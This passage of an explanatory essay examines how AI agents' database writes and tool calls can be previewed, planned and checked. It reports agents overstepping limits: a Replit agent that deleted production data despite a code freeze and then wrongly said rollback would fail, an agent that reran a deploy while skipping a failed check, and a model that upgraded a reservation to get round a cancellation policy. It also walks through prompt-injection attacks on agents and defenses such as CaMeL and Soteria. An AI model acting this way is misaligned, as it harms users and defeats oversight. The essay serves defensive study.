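It removes four rows, one for the department and three for Brown, Smith and Pullum. Counting the departments that meet the condition gives 1. SQLite, a widely used database engine, also reports 1 after running the statement, because its usual counter covers only direct changes. A second counter, described in SQLite's *Total Number Of Rows Modified*, includes changes made by triggers and linked tables and would go up by four. If a developer uses the first counter for a trial run, the user won't see the other three deletions. Comparing all the tables before and after the run would reveal them.

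A trial run can cause harm if the statement calls a function that sends an email. ROLLBACK can't undo the email, and running the statement again after approval sends a second one. A list of affected tables does not show such function calls. According to *execute-write-sql*, Datasette checks permissions for each table but does not separately restrict the functions a statement can call.

Other effects come later. At the end of the month, a payroll program might read Brown's new department and charge Brown's salary to Marketing's budget. A preview of the update shows the new department, but not what other programs will do with it.

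In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent whose single request to a web service starts background jobs, calls other companies' software, writes files and updates a database. A database branch would isolate only the database update. They consider database branches "necessary but not sufficient" and have built a tool that also saves the state of files and running programs. It can save a gigabyte of this state in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool.

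That still doesn't cover services run by somebody else. Their example is an agent that prepares a company's taxes. A mistake in estimating revenue only produces a wrong number, but once the agent files the return, the company has submitted a legally binding document. They suggest that outside services should offer versioned interfaces, or that developers should approximate these interfaces by replaying a service's past responses or simulating the service with a model. But a simulated tax office may respond differently from the real one. Without a reliable simulation, the user can inspect only the call the agent is about to send.

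## Tool calls and plans as formal queries

When an outside service offers no preview, the reviewer has to judge the call itself. Suppose an agent is about to give a customer of an online shop a $10 credit:

```
{
  "name": "credit_customer",
  "arguments": { "customer_id": 4127, "amount": 10 }
}
```

Like SQL, this message has exact syntax, and a program can check that both arguments are numbers. But an UPDATE that sets `credit = credit + 10` shows what will happen to the stored balance, and the tool call does not. The tool might add $10 to the balance or set it to $10, and it might also email the customer a receipt. What it does depends on its code, which the reviewer usually can't see and which its developer can change without changing the format of the call.

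A task also tends to need many calls, and the arguments of later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a user asks an agent to "Give every customer whose order is late a $10 credit and email them an apology," and 40 orders are late, two of them placed by the same customer, Lee. The agent can't write the credit calls until it has looked up the orders, so none of its messages contains all the calls for the request.

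### Commands to other software in ASK and Janus

Some NLIDBs already had this problem. Androutsopoulos and colleagues note that ASK could pass requests to outside databases, electronic mail programs and other applications. Users typed all of these requests in English. In a 1983 demonstration in Thompson and Thompson's *Introducing ASK, A Simple Knowledgeable System*, the user types "Mail Budget Plans to each section manager". ASK replies that it has sent the document to each section manager. It doesn't list the managers or ask for confirmation.

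ASK showed what it took a pronoun to refer to in commands, as it did in questions. When the user told ASK to remove "it" from the mailbox, ASK repeated the command with "my mail from John Smith" after "it", and then reported that it had removed the mail. The user could spot a wrong reading only after the mail was gone.

Another part of the demonstration shows that a command's effect can depend on definitions the user doesn't see. The user types "The home port of Maru is Boston", and ASK replaces London with Boston. The user then types "The cargo of Maru is coal", and ASK adds coal to the existing wheat. The sentences have the same form, but somebody had defined a home port as a single value and cargo as a list. The credit tool also leaves open whether a new value replaces the old one or is added to it.

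Janus, which Bobrow, Resnik and Weischedel describe in *Multiple Underlying Systems* (1990), combined several programs to answer one request. It first translated the request into a logical formula, then looked for an efficient combination of the programs' services that covered every part of the formula. For "Display the destroyers within 500 miles of Vinson", it took the ships and their locations from a database, had an expert system calculate the distances, used a third program to compare them with 500 miles, and sent the result to a display.

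Each service had a record with its inputs, its output, the piece of logic it computed, the code to call and an estimated cost. Two services calculated the distance between ships. One used a great circle, the shortest line over the globe, and had an estimated cost of 1. The other used shipping lanes to avoid land and had an estimated cost of 5. Their records listed the same inputs, output and logic, so someone reading only the formula could not tell which distance the answer would use.

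Bobrow and colleagues limited Janus to writing simple programs. Data flowed in one direction, loops could only go through finite lists, and only the last step could have side effects. They thought other natural-language systems typically had the same restriction on side effects. The restriction would rule out the shop's request, which needs both a credit and an email, unless a programmer had supplied a routine that did both. But it also meant that Janus finished looking things up before it changed anything.

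### Showing each call as it comes

Most agents decide on one call at a time. An agent handling the late orders might make one call to find them, 40 to credit the customers and 40 to send the emails. If the client program shows every call, the user gets 81 dialogs.

Each dialog usefully shows actual values. The user can see that customer 4127 is about to receive $10, but not why the agent chose that customer. To check, the user would have to find the lookup result from many calls earlier. Lee's two credits each look correct, and 30 other dialogs may separate them. If the user notices the duplicate at Lee's second dialog and stops the agent, the credits already given stay in place.

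An injected instruction can be just as hard to notice. Suppose a courier's note on one order contains an instruction to credit another account. The agent reads the note and issues a call with the same name and format as the others. A $500 credit might stand out, but a $10 credit to the wrong account would not.

Working one call at a time does let the agent respond to what happens. If an email address is invalid, the agent can look for another, and if an order arrives in the meantime, it can skip that customer. It can adapt because it reads each result before choosing the next action, but that is also how the courier's note can affect the credits.

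### A narrow request and a fixed query builder

A developer can limit what the agent is able to ask for. Microsoft's *Considering NL2SQL?* (2026) presents SQL MCP Server, which doesn't accept SQL from the model. The model fills in a short JSON request, and ordinary code turns it into a query. Microsoft's example looks up the cast of a television series. A request of the same kind for late orders could look like this:

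```
{
  "entity": "Orders",
  "select": "CustomerId,Email",
  "filter": "DaysLate gt 0",
  "orderby": [ "CustomerId asc" ],
  "first": 100
}
```

The server would build this SQL from it:

```
SELECT TOP (100) [CustomerId], [Email]
FROM [dbo].[Orders]
WHERE [DaysLate] > @param0
ORDER BY [CustomerId] ASC;
```

The number 0 reaches the database separately, as the value of `@param0`. This protects against SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types SQL into a form and it runs as part of the program's query. A value sent as a parameter can't add a condition or a second statement, whatever text it contains.

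An entity is a name an administrator gives to a table, a view (a stored query that behaves like a table) or a stored procedure. The administrator decides which fields and operations each role may use, and the agent sees only those allowed for its current role. The administrator can also add descriptions for the model, such as the instruction in Microsoft's example to use the cast entity instead of joining three tables.

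Like the logical query in Masque, the JSON uses terms that somebody has linked to the database by hand. But a logical query could combine any predicates that shared a variable, so it could express questions nobody had prepared for. The request above names one entity, so if the shop kept email addresses in a separate table, an administrator would first have to create an entity that joined the tables. An administrator could also prevent duplicate results this way, by creating an entity called CustomersWithLateOrders that lists Lee once.

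Microsoft recommends this design partly because it thinks users can't realistically review every query. They would need to know both SQL and the data, and might approve incorrect queries when overwhelmed. The server's SQL always follows the configured rules, but a language model still writes the JSON and can produce a different filter from one run to the next. If the model sets `first` to 20, the server correctly builds a query that leaves out half of the late orders.

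The narrow request still needs to be checked, but it is easier to check. A program could show the five fields to someone who doesn't know SQL, and a developer can test the query builder in advance. Microsoft still sees a use for model-written SQL in development and data exploration, where a mistake does less harm.

The server can also permit writes, and an administrator could offer a stored procedure that credits a customer. The reviewer would then see the procedure's name and arguments, as with any tool call. Sending the emails would require a different tool, so the agent would have to pass the results from one tool to the other.

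### One statement for a query and an action

A command language can include both the lookup and the action. In ThingTalk, a language for virtual assistants developed at Stanford, a statement has the form "query ⇒ action", and data flows from left to right. Lam, Campagna and colleagues (2022), in *ThingTalk*, give the example of playing songs by Adele, which searches a table of songs and passes the results to a player. In the same simplified notation, the credits would be:

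```
@Shop.Order(), days_late > 0
    ⇒ @Shop.Credit(customer = customer_id, amount = 10)
```

*Genie* (Campagna, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes how the assistant can turn a ThingTalk program back into a standard English sentence for the user to confirm before it runs. This read-back is built into ThingTalk, where every construct has English templates. The templates take account of types, much as REMIT did, so ≥ becomes "hotter than" for a temperature and "farther than" for a distance. These phrases don't distinguish > from ≥, so a user who relied on them could miss that the program used the wrong one.

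The 2019 version also strictly separates query functions, which return data and have no side effects, from action functions, which have side effects and return no data. A program can therefore run all the queries first without changing anything, provided that developers have labeled their functions correctly. However, no step can use an action's result, so the apology could not include a reference number from the credit tool.

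In the 2022 version, a request can contain several statements, so the emails could go in a second statement with its own query. If an order arrived between the two statements, its customer would get a credit but no apology.

ThingTalk queries return lists, and an action applies to each result without a visible loop. As Campagna and colleagues explain, this lets users think of an action on a single item. Commands are then easier to say and translate, but a command such as "credit customers whose orders are late" doesn't show whether it will affect four customers or forty thousand.

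The 2019 translator was correct for 62% of realistic commands, so users had good reason to read the confirmation. In *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (2024), developers specify which fields need confirmation, and a conventional program checks this before running any action, so the language model can't skip the confirmation.

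### Writing the whole task as a program

The shop's request requires a lookup, two actions per order and perhaps reading some free text. An agent can write all of this as a program before it acts. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses such a program to defend against prompt injection.

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models, one that can use tools but never sees untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in this design. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the model without tools has to extract the address. An instruction in the notes can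 make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from. It handles a request in these steps:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables, which the privileged model doesn't see.
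3. When the program needs something from free text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that looks at the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

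For the late orders, the privileged model might write this:

```
orders = get_late_orders()
for order in orders:
    reason = query_quarantined_llm(
        f"Why is this order late? {order.courier_note}",
        output_schema=str)
    credit_customer(order.customer_id, 10)
    send_email(
        recipient=order.email,
        subject="Your late order",
        body=f"We are sorry. {reason}")
```

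An instruction in a courier's note can't add a credit to another account, because the model wrote the program without access to the note. The program has one credit call, whose customer and amount don't depend on the note. A reader of the program can also see that it goes through orders instead of customers, and that Lee will therefore get $20.

The note can still affect the email, since `reason` comes from the note. An attacker could get the quarantined model to return "Call this number to claim your refund", and the shop would send that to a customer. The interpreter records that the text came from an untrusted source, so a policy could block emails containing untrusted text, but then the shop couldn't use notes to explain delays by email.

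Willison describes a policy that allows an email to a known, trusted recipient and asks the user about any other. If the shop treats addresses typed in by customers as untrusted, the user is asked about each of the 40 emails, but if it trusts them, the emails go out without questions. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that frequent questions lead to "user fatigue", where people approve everything. Someone also has to write these policies and keep them up to date.

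### CaMeL's results and costs

AgentDojo is the usual test for such defenses. It has 97 tasks in simulated workspace, Slack, travel and banking environments, plus versions of these tasks with instructions injected into the data the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Later tests by others support this claim as far as security is concerned, but many ordinary tasks failed in those tests.

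*SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without attacks. The paper's own system, which makes one call at a time as usual, completed 59 and let through a small share of the attacks. In tests for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies turned on. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. The tests used different models and settings, so these figures give a range instead of a single score.

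Some of the failures come from the policies and others from the plans. Nikolaou and colleagues found that 22 tasks failed both with CaMeL alone and with their extended version because the model's program didn't do what the user had asked, and they expect a stronger model to do better. A program can pass every policy and still be a mistranslation, because CaMeL protects the plan from attackers but doesn't compare it with what the user meant.

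CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defense. With small models, *CapLite* (2026) measured 93,700 tokens per task for CaMeL and 28,000 without a defense. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks in these tests. CapLite, a defense designed for small models, stopped them all, completed about as many tasks and used 17,100 tokens per task.

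The policies can block legitimate tasks, because many of these require the agent to act on outside data. An agent that pays a bill has to take the amount from the bill. *The LLMbda Calculus* proposes endorsement, in which the program explicitly marks a value as trusted at a certain point. The shop could, for example, endorse an email address that the customer confirmed when opening the account. The paper's agent, Randori, completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with policies. But an endorsement gives an attacker an opening if the reason for trusting the value is wrong, and the paper reports some loss of security.

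### Plans that last or involve several agents

A plan protects an agent only as long as the model that writes the plan receives no untrusted text. This is harder to ensure when the agent remembers earlier work. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save an invoice's details and on Tuesday to pay it. If the invoice contains a malicious instruction, the attack takes effect when the agent loads that instruction into Tuesday's prompt.

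Their system, SPA, keeps the saved invoice out of the prompt. The planning model sees a description such as "invoice details" and the data's format, and can write a step that retrieves the invoice during execution. That step also retrieves the invoice's stored label, so the payment tool's rules still apply. The model writes the whole plan once, in a small language with six kinds of steps. A program checks the plan before any tool runs, and an interpreter then executes it unchanged. CaMeL instead checks its policies at each call, so it could block the first apology after the first customer has already received a credit.

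Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, with and without SPA's rules on where data may flow. Without the rules, SPA completed 53.0% of the tasks and 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. With them, no attack succeeded, but SPA completed only 29.0% of the tasks. In this test, fixing the plan in advance provided almost all the security. The test probably overstates how secure plans are without flow rules, because it mostly planted instructions for the agent to follow, and an attacker who only changes the account number on an invoice doesn't need to plant any.

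Handing part of a task to another agent causes a related problem. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asks the main agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The main agent gets the data from an SQL agent and passes the summary to a notification agent. One database entry contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

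The plans of the main agent and the SQL agent stay the same because their planning models never receive the data. But the main agent puts the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats the message as a request from its user. The notification agent's planning model reads the injected instruction and also plans an email to the outsider. Someone inspecting only the main agent's plan would see a call to the notification agent with a variable in it, but no email.

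Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that the second planning model sees only the instructions. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it individually and 0.0% with separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks after the change, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

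### Plans that depend on what they find

Sometimes the instructions for a task are in the untrusted data. If a user types "Do what the warehouse manager asks in today's email", a model that can't read the email can't plan the work. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe this as a fundamental limitation of designs that separate planning from untrusted data. If the model read the email before planning, the plan could follow the manager's instructions, but also any that someone else had put there.

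A plan can include branches for results that its author foresees. The shop's program could check whether an order has arrived since the lookup, or skip a customer without an email address. Foerster and colleagues took this much further when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking. The planning model has no access to the screen, so its plan must cover cookie notices, login pages and failed clicks in advance. Before each action, the program queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen and takes the branch that matches the answer.

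These plans were much longer than those for AgentDojo:

| average per plan | AgentDojo | computer use |
|---|---|---|
| lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of a computer-use plan was fallbacks that a given run didn't use. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of unrestricted leading models. That is good for a program written without seeing the screen, but few users would read 213 lines to approve a task they could do themselves in a few minutes.

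Branches also let an attacker choose which part of a plan runs. In one test, Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent followed it, clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. In the shop, a program might refund the whole order if the courier's note reports a lost package and give a $10 credit otherwise. Whoever writes the note then decides which customers get a refund, so a reviewer should read such a program as permission for up to 40 refunds.

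Fides, another design with a privileged and a quarantined model, plans one action at a time and hides the tools' outputs from the planning model. This avoids the need to write a long program in advance, but leaves the reviewer without a complete plan to inspect.

### The number of actions in a loop

The text of the shop's program is the same whether `get_late_orders` returns 40 orders or every late order since the company opened. The text of an UPDATE doesn't show how many rows it will change either, but a database can count the rows that match its condition before running it. With a loop of tool calls, the number of orders isn't known until the lookup has run.

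Nikolaou and colleagues' checker treats a loop as a choice, after each round, between repeating and leaving. This lets it check a rule such as "never email an untrusted address" without knowing how many times the loop will run.

For many tasks, the simplest solution is to run the lookup first and show the user the resulting actions before taking any of them. The program would retrieve the 40 orders, stop, and display 40 credits with a total of $400. Lee would appear twice in a row if the list were sorted by customer. The user could correct this and approve everything at once, instead of answering 80 dialogs. The program would then have to issue the credits from the saved list, since a second lookup might find different orders.

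This works when all the lookups can come before the changes, as they did in Janus. It only partly works if a later step needs the result of an earlier change. For example, if the emails must include a reference number that the credit tool creates, the program can show the recipients in advance but not the full text.

### Tools that differ from their descriptions

Stopping before the first change also requires knowing which calls make changes. The program relies on `get_late_orders` only reading data, but the tool's description may be wrong about this, as it was for MongoDB's aggregate tool. The description of `credit_customer` may also omit that the tool emails a receipt. Every customer would then get two messages, and nothing in the program would show why.

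A malicious developer can influence an agent's plan before any tool has run by writing a dishonest tool description, because the agent's prompt normally includes the name, description and input format of every tool. For instance, a description could claim that the developer's own tool is the required way to send email. Girrens and Wang include this in the attacks they consider.

ACE, an earlier design, therefore hides the installed tools from the planning model. The model works from the user's request alone and invents the tools it needs, such as one that sends an email. A later stage matches each invented tool to an installed one. SPA offers this as an option, but about three quarters of the test runs in this mode failed because the system couldn't find a match. Without flow rules, SPA completed 14.1% of the tasks in this mode, compared with 53.0% when the model could see the installed tools.

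Even a correct match doesn't show what the installed tool will do. SPA checks that each result has the declared format, but a false result can pass that check. It can also run a tool in a container with no network access, so the tool can't send data elsewhere. A tool that sends email needs network access, so the shop would have to trust whoever wrote it.

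## Checks that software makes on a proposed action

The shop may have to trust the author of its email tool, but it can still control which calls reach that tool. A program outside the model can test each SQL statement or tool call and refuse to pass it on. Such checks differ mainly in how much they take into account:

| check | input | question it settles | what gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| permission | the operation, the table and the account's rights | May this account do this at all? | harmful use of a right the account has |
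| rule on one statement or call | its text or arguments | Does it have an allowed form? | an allowed form with a harmful effect |
| rule on a sequence | all calls so far and their results | Did the required steps come first? | the right steps for the wrong purpose |
| integrity constraint | the data as the write would leave it | Is the new data valid? | valid data that nobody asked for |
| second model | the user's messages and the proposed call | Does the action fit the request? | whatever the model misjudges |

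### Permissions and instructions

Of these checks, a permission check needs the least information. Ijaz's query program uses a read-only connection, so the database rejects every INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or DROP, regardless of why the model wrote it. Ijaz considers this more reliable than instructions in the prompt alone.

An incident in July 2025 shows the difference. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted data from the production database anyway. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

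Both of Lemkin's orders were text instructions to the model. The agent had permission to delete data from the production database, so nothing outside the model prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced a "planning-only" mode, better rollback and automatic separation of development and production databases. The separation would "prevent this categorically", Masad said, according to Tom's Hardware. That is plausible for an agent that only develops software, but an agent that updates production data needs the access that the separation removes.

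More recent cases come from the AI company Anthropic, which keeps a log of misbehavior by its own agents. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that attempted migrations on a production database. In another case, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. A check that an agent can skip this way is closer to an instruction than to a permission.

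Permissions are also coarse. An account that may update the departments table can make anyone the manager of Sales.

### Rules on a single statement or call

A program can look more closely at the statement itself. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system that checks an agent's calls against formal rules. Three of its database rules concern the text of a query:

- It must not contain "DROP TABLE", "DROP DATABASE" or "TRUNCATE".
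- If it contains "DELETE", it must also contain "WHERE".
- If it contains "UPDATE", it must also contain "WHERE".

The second rule guards against a common accident, in which somebody forgets the condition and empties the table. This statement obeys the rule:

```
DELETE FROM employees WHERE salary > 0;
```

The statement still deletes all five employees, because they all earn more than zero. The rule doesn't prevent this because it checks the statement's form, while the harm depends on the data.

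Matching text also causes simpler errors. `DELETE FROM employees; -- WHERE` passes the check because the required word occurs in a comment. A SELECT that searches customer messages for the phrase "DROP TABLE" fails the check, although it changes nothing. A program that parsed the SQL would avoid both mistakes, but it would still accept `salary > 0` as an ordinary condition. A limit on the number of matching rows would check the statement's effect, but the UPDATE that gave Sales a new manager would still pass.

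For tool calls, rules can restrict the arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that compares every call with a list of "allow" and "forbid" rules. Forbid rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For the shop's late orders, the list might look like this in simplified notation:

```
allow get_late_orders
allow credit_customer when amount = 10
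allow send_email
```

These rules would block a $500 credit but allow a $10 credit to the wrong account. They would also allow Lee's second credit, because Progent checks each call separately.

A language model writes the first list of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any untrusted data. As results come in, the model can propose changes. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, then compares the new rules with the old ones. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't, Progent adopts them automatically. If they allow any additional call, somebody has to approve them, or Progent follows a setting chosen in advance.

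After the lookup, for instance, the model could limit credits to the 39 customers with late orders. That would protect everyone else's account, unless text in a courier's note led the model to add the attacker's account to the list. A list of 40 customers is still narrower than "any customer", so Progent would adopt it without asking for approval.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. Progent approved every expansion of the rules automatically in these tests, to simulate a careless user, so the improvement came from the quality of the model's rules and the solver contributed little. The first list alone, never updated, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. With a security-conscious reviewer, no attack succeeded. Only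 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete handwritten policies, which are easy to get wrong, and that malicious text in a tool's result could lead the update step to loosen the rules. The solver addresses the second objection only if someone then rejects the looser rules.

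Rules also block harmless actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. One example rule is triggered by a bank transfer and checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it asks the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider.

In one test, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to write and run 25 kinds of risky programs. Their rules caught more than 90% of the risky programs. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and found that 58 were harmless. In another test, with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

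These rules did well partly because Wang and colleagues wrote them from descriptions of the risks in the test. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) ran a small set of AgentSpec rules on recordings of agents that had drifted from their role or rewritten their goal. The rules covered destructive file deletion, sending data to a website and accessing system files, but an agent can pursue the wrong goal without doing any of these.

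### Rules on the order of calls

Lee's second credit is a mistake only because there was a first one. To catch it, a program has to look at the trace, the list of all calls so far with their arguments and results. Soteria's rules are formulas of first-order logic about the trace. One of them applies to an airline's agent:

```
∀ c: Cancel-Resv. ∃ d: No-Flown.
    d ≺ c  ∧  d.rid = c.rid  ∧  d.result = true
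```

Every call c that cancels a reservation must follow a call d that checked the same reservation and confirmed that the passenger has not flown any part of it. Another symbol tracks where a value came from, so a rule can require the agent to take a refund amount from the stored reservation instead of making one up. For databases, Soteria requires an agent to look up a table's structure before inserting or updating rows in it. The shop could block Lee's second credit by adding a rule that no two credit calls may name the same customer.

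He and colleagues had a language model draft the rules from written policies and then corrected them by hand. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

Soteria applies the rules twice. The agent first writes a plan in a restricted language with steps, branches and end points. Soteria translates the plan for Dafny, an automatic program verifier, which tries to prove that:

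- every call meets the conditions that its tool requires
- the plan can't get stuck halfway
- every path through the plan obeys every rule

One plan looks up a reservation, checks when the customer booked, and cancels it if that was within the last 24 hours. The path to the cancellation does not include a No-Flown call, so Dafny rejects the plan before any tool runs. Soteria sends the error back to the planning model, which can retry up to eight times. If no version passes completely, the agent works from the best partly verified one.

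The agent may also depart from its plan, so a monitor tests each call again just before it runs. The monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and evaluates the rules. If the agent tries to cancel too early, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that the flight check has to come first. The agent can then consult the plan for a permitted next step. Some rules require a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it. The monitor can't tell whether these rules will be met when the agent writes the file, so Soteria checks that the plan includes the later step and checks again at the end of the task.

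He and colleagues compared Soteria with other methods on 207 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models they tested, completed without breaking a rule. In the second column, the policy in its prompt was the model's only safeguard. In the third, a second call to the same model judged each action, using the NeMo Guardrails toolkit.

| benchmark | policy in the prompt | model as judge | AgentSpec | Soteria |
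|---|---|---|---|---|
| airline | 52.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| retail | 46.5 | 38.6 | 37.7 | 90.4 |
| files and terminal | 11.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 18.6 |

With only the policy in its prompt, Opus broke 11 rules in the 50 airline tasks, which is further evidence that instructing a model to follow rules doesn't ensure that it will. With Soteria, none of the four models broke any rule on any benchmark. The monitor enforced the same rules that defined a violation, so this result is less informative than the higher completion rates. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the information for a retail request and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change.

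The gain was smaller in five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Soteria also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

An agent can defeat the purpose of a set of rules without breaking any of them. The airline allows customers to cancel business-class reservations. In a run without safeguards, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then canceled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of their 24 airline rules seems to forbid it. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and made the flight check could apparently still cancel it.

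### Constraints on the resulting data

Databases have long been able to test the outcome of a write. An integrity constraint is a condition that stored data must always meet, such as Davidson and Kaplan's limit of $45,000 on salaries. With salaries in thousands, a designer can add it like this:

```
ALTER TABLE employees ADD CHECK (salary <= 45);
```

Suppose an agent then tries to double everyone's pay:

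```
UPDATE employees SET salary = salary * 2;
```

The database rejects the statement because it would raise Brown's salary to 50, even though the statement itself contains no number above 45. All five salaries stay unchanged. The result would be the same however the statement was worded and whichever program or person sent it.

Most database systems support only a few kinds of constraint, mainly conditions on a single row, unique values and references from one table to another. Developers usually put all other constraints in the application that writes to the database. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) point out in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* that agents often bypass the application and send their own SQL.

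To see what happens then, they took a university database and six constraints that its schema did not contain. One barred instructors from advising more than five students. Another required people with the same role to have the same access profile, and the other four required IDs, names or email addresses to be unique across several tables. For each constraint, they described one write and had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra produce the SQL five times each, first without mentioning the constraints and then with all six in the prompt.

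| SQL that the models wrote | not told of the constraints | told of them |
|---|---|---|
| a plain write with no check | 60 | 4 |
| a write that does nothing if it would break the constraint | 0 | 40 |
| a check that raises an error | 0 | 15 |
| no answer | 0 | 1 |

The results in the first column are unsurprising, since the models had no information about the constraints. An agent that connects to a company's database and reads only the schema would also lack that information.

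Telling the models helped, but it created new problems. The most common answer resembled this one, which makes Kim the advisor of Lopez:

```
UPDATE students SET advisor = 'Kim'
WHERE name = 'Lopez'
AND (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students
     WHERE advisor = 'Kim') < 5;
```

If Kim already has five students, the statement changes zero rows and the database reports no error. An agent that doesn't check the row count may tell the user that Lopez has an advisor.

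The check can also fail when two agents write at once. If Kim has four students, both agents may count four before either saves its change, and Kim ends up with six. PostgreSQL's general solution is a stricter transaction mode that cancels one of the conflicting writes so that the program can try again. Only one of the 60 answers used it. Some others locked tables, and one locked seven of the eight tables to insert a single row.

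The counts are a rough guide because Kalumin and Deshpande read the SQL without running it under load and tried only one write per constraint. They conclude that constraints belong in the database. The database outlasts code that an agent may write for one task and then discard, and it is the last place where software can stop a bad write.

Current products make this difficult. The SQL standard has included a command for constraints across tables, CREATE ASSERTION, since 1992, but Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major system that supports it, Oracle 26ai, and that with significant limitations. Their PostgreSQL extension enforces several such constraints and, in their tests, ran up to 2.41 times as fast as the better of the correct alternatives. So far they have had to write the code for each kind of constraint by hand.

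Checking a constraint doesn't reveal which valid state the user wanted. For example, the database is valid whether Brown moves to Marketing or Baker takes over Sales.

### A second model that reads the request

To detect that difference, a check must compare the action with the user's words, which requires some understanding of language. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, makes this comparison in place of a human approver.

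The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's comments, which might present a risky action as safe, or the tools' results, which could contain injected instructions. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, it considers the same input again, reasoning step by step. Its prompt contains more than 20 rules about what to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside the company and turning off logs. The classifier must then consider exceptions to these rules and whether the user authorized the action. It must also judge commands by what they would do, so if the agent writes a script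 and then runs it, the classifier has to consider the script's contents.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent may well have had permission to delete jobs, and the command could have been well formed. But the classifier would block the deletion because the user never said which job to cancel, and this one might belong to a colleague.

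Withholding the tools' results from the classifier prevents it from catching some errors. In the shop, it would see the user's request and a credit for customer 4127, but not the list of late orders, so it couldn't tell whether customer 4127 was on the list.

The classifier can also detect a danger but wrongly infer that the user agreed to it, as happened in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. For example, it might take "Clean up the PR", where a PR is a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. In Anthropic's test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than the user intended.

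A judge that is the same model as the agent may add little. In airline tests by He and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini followed all the rules in 64% of tasks on its own and in 76% with a judge. Opus followed them all in 82% of tasks, with or without a judge.

### Choosing which actions need review

If every action went to a reviewer, an agent would save little work, so most systems first sort actions by risk. In the database assistant that Phan, Mai and colleagues (2025) present in *AskDB*, the agent does the sorting itself. It classes a request as high-risk if it involves:

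- a command that changes the database
- a table that may be very large or contain sensitive information
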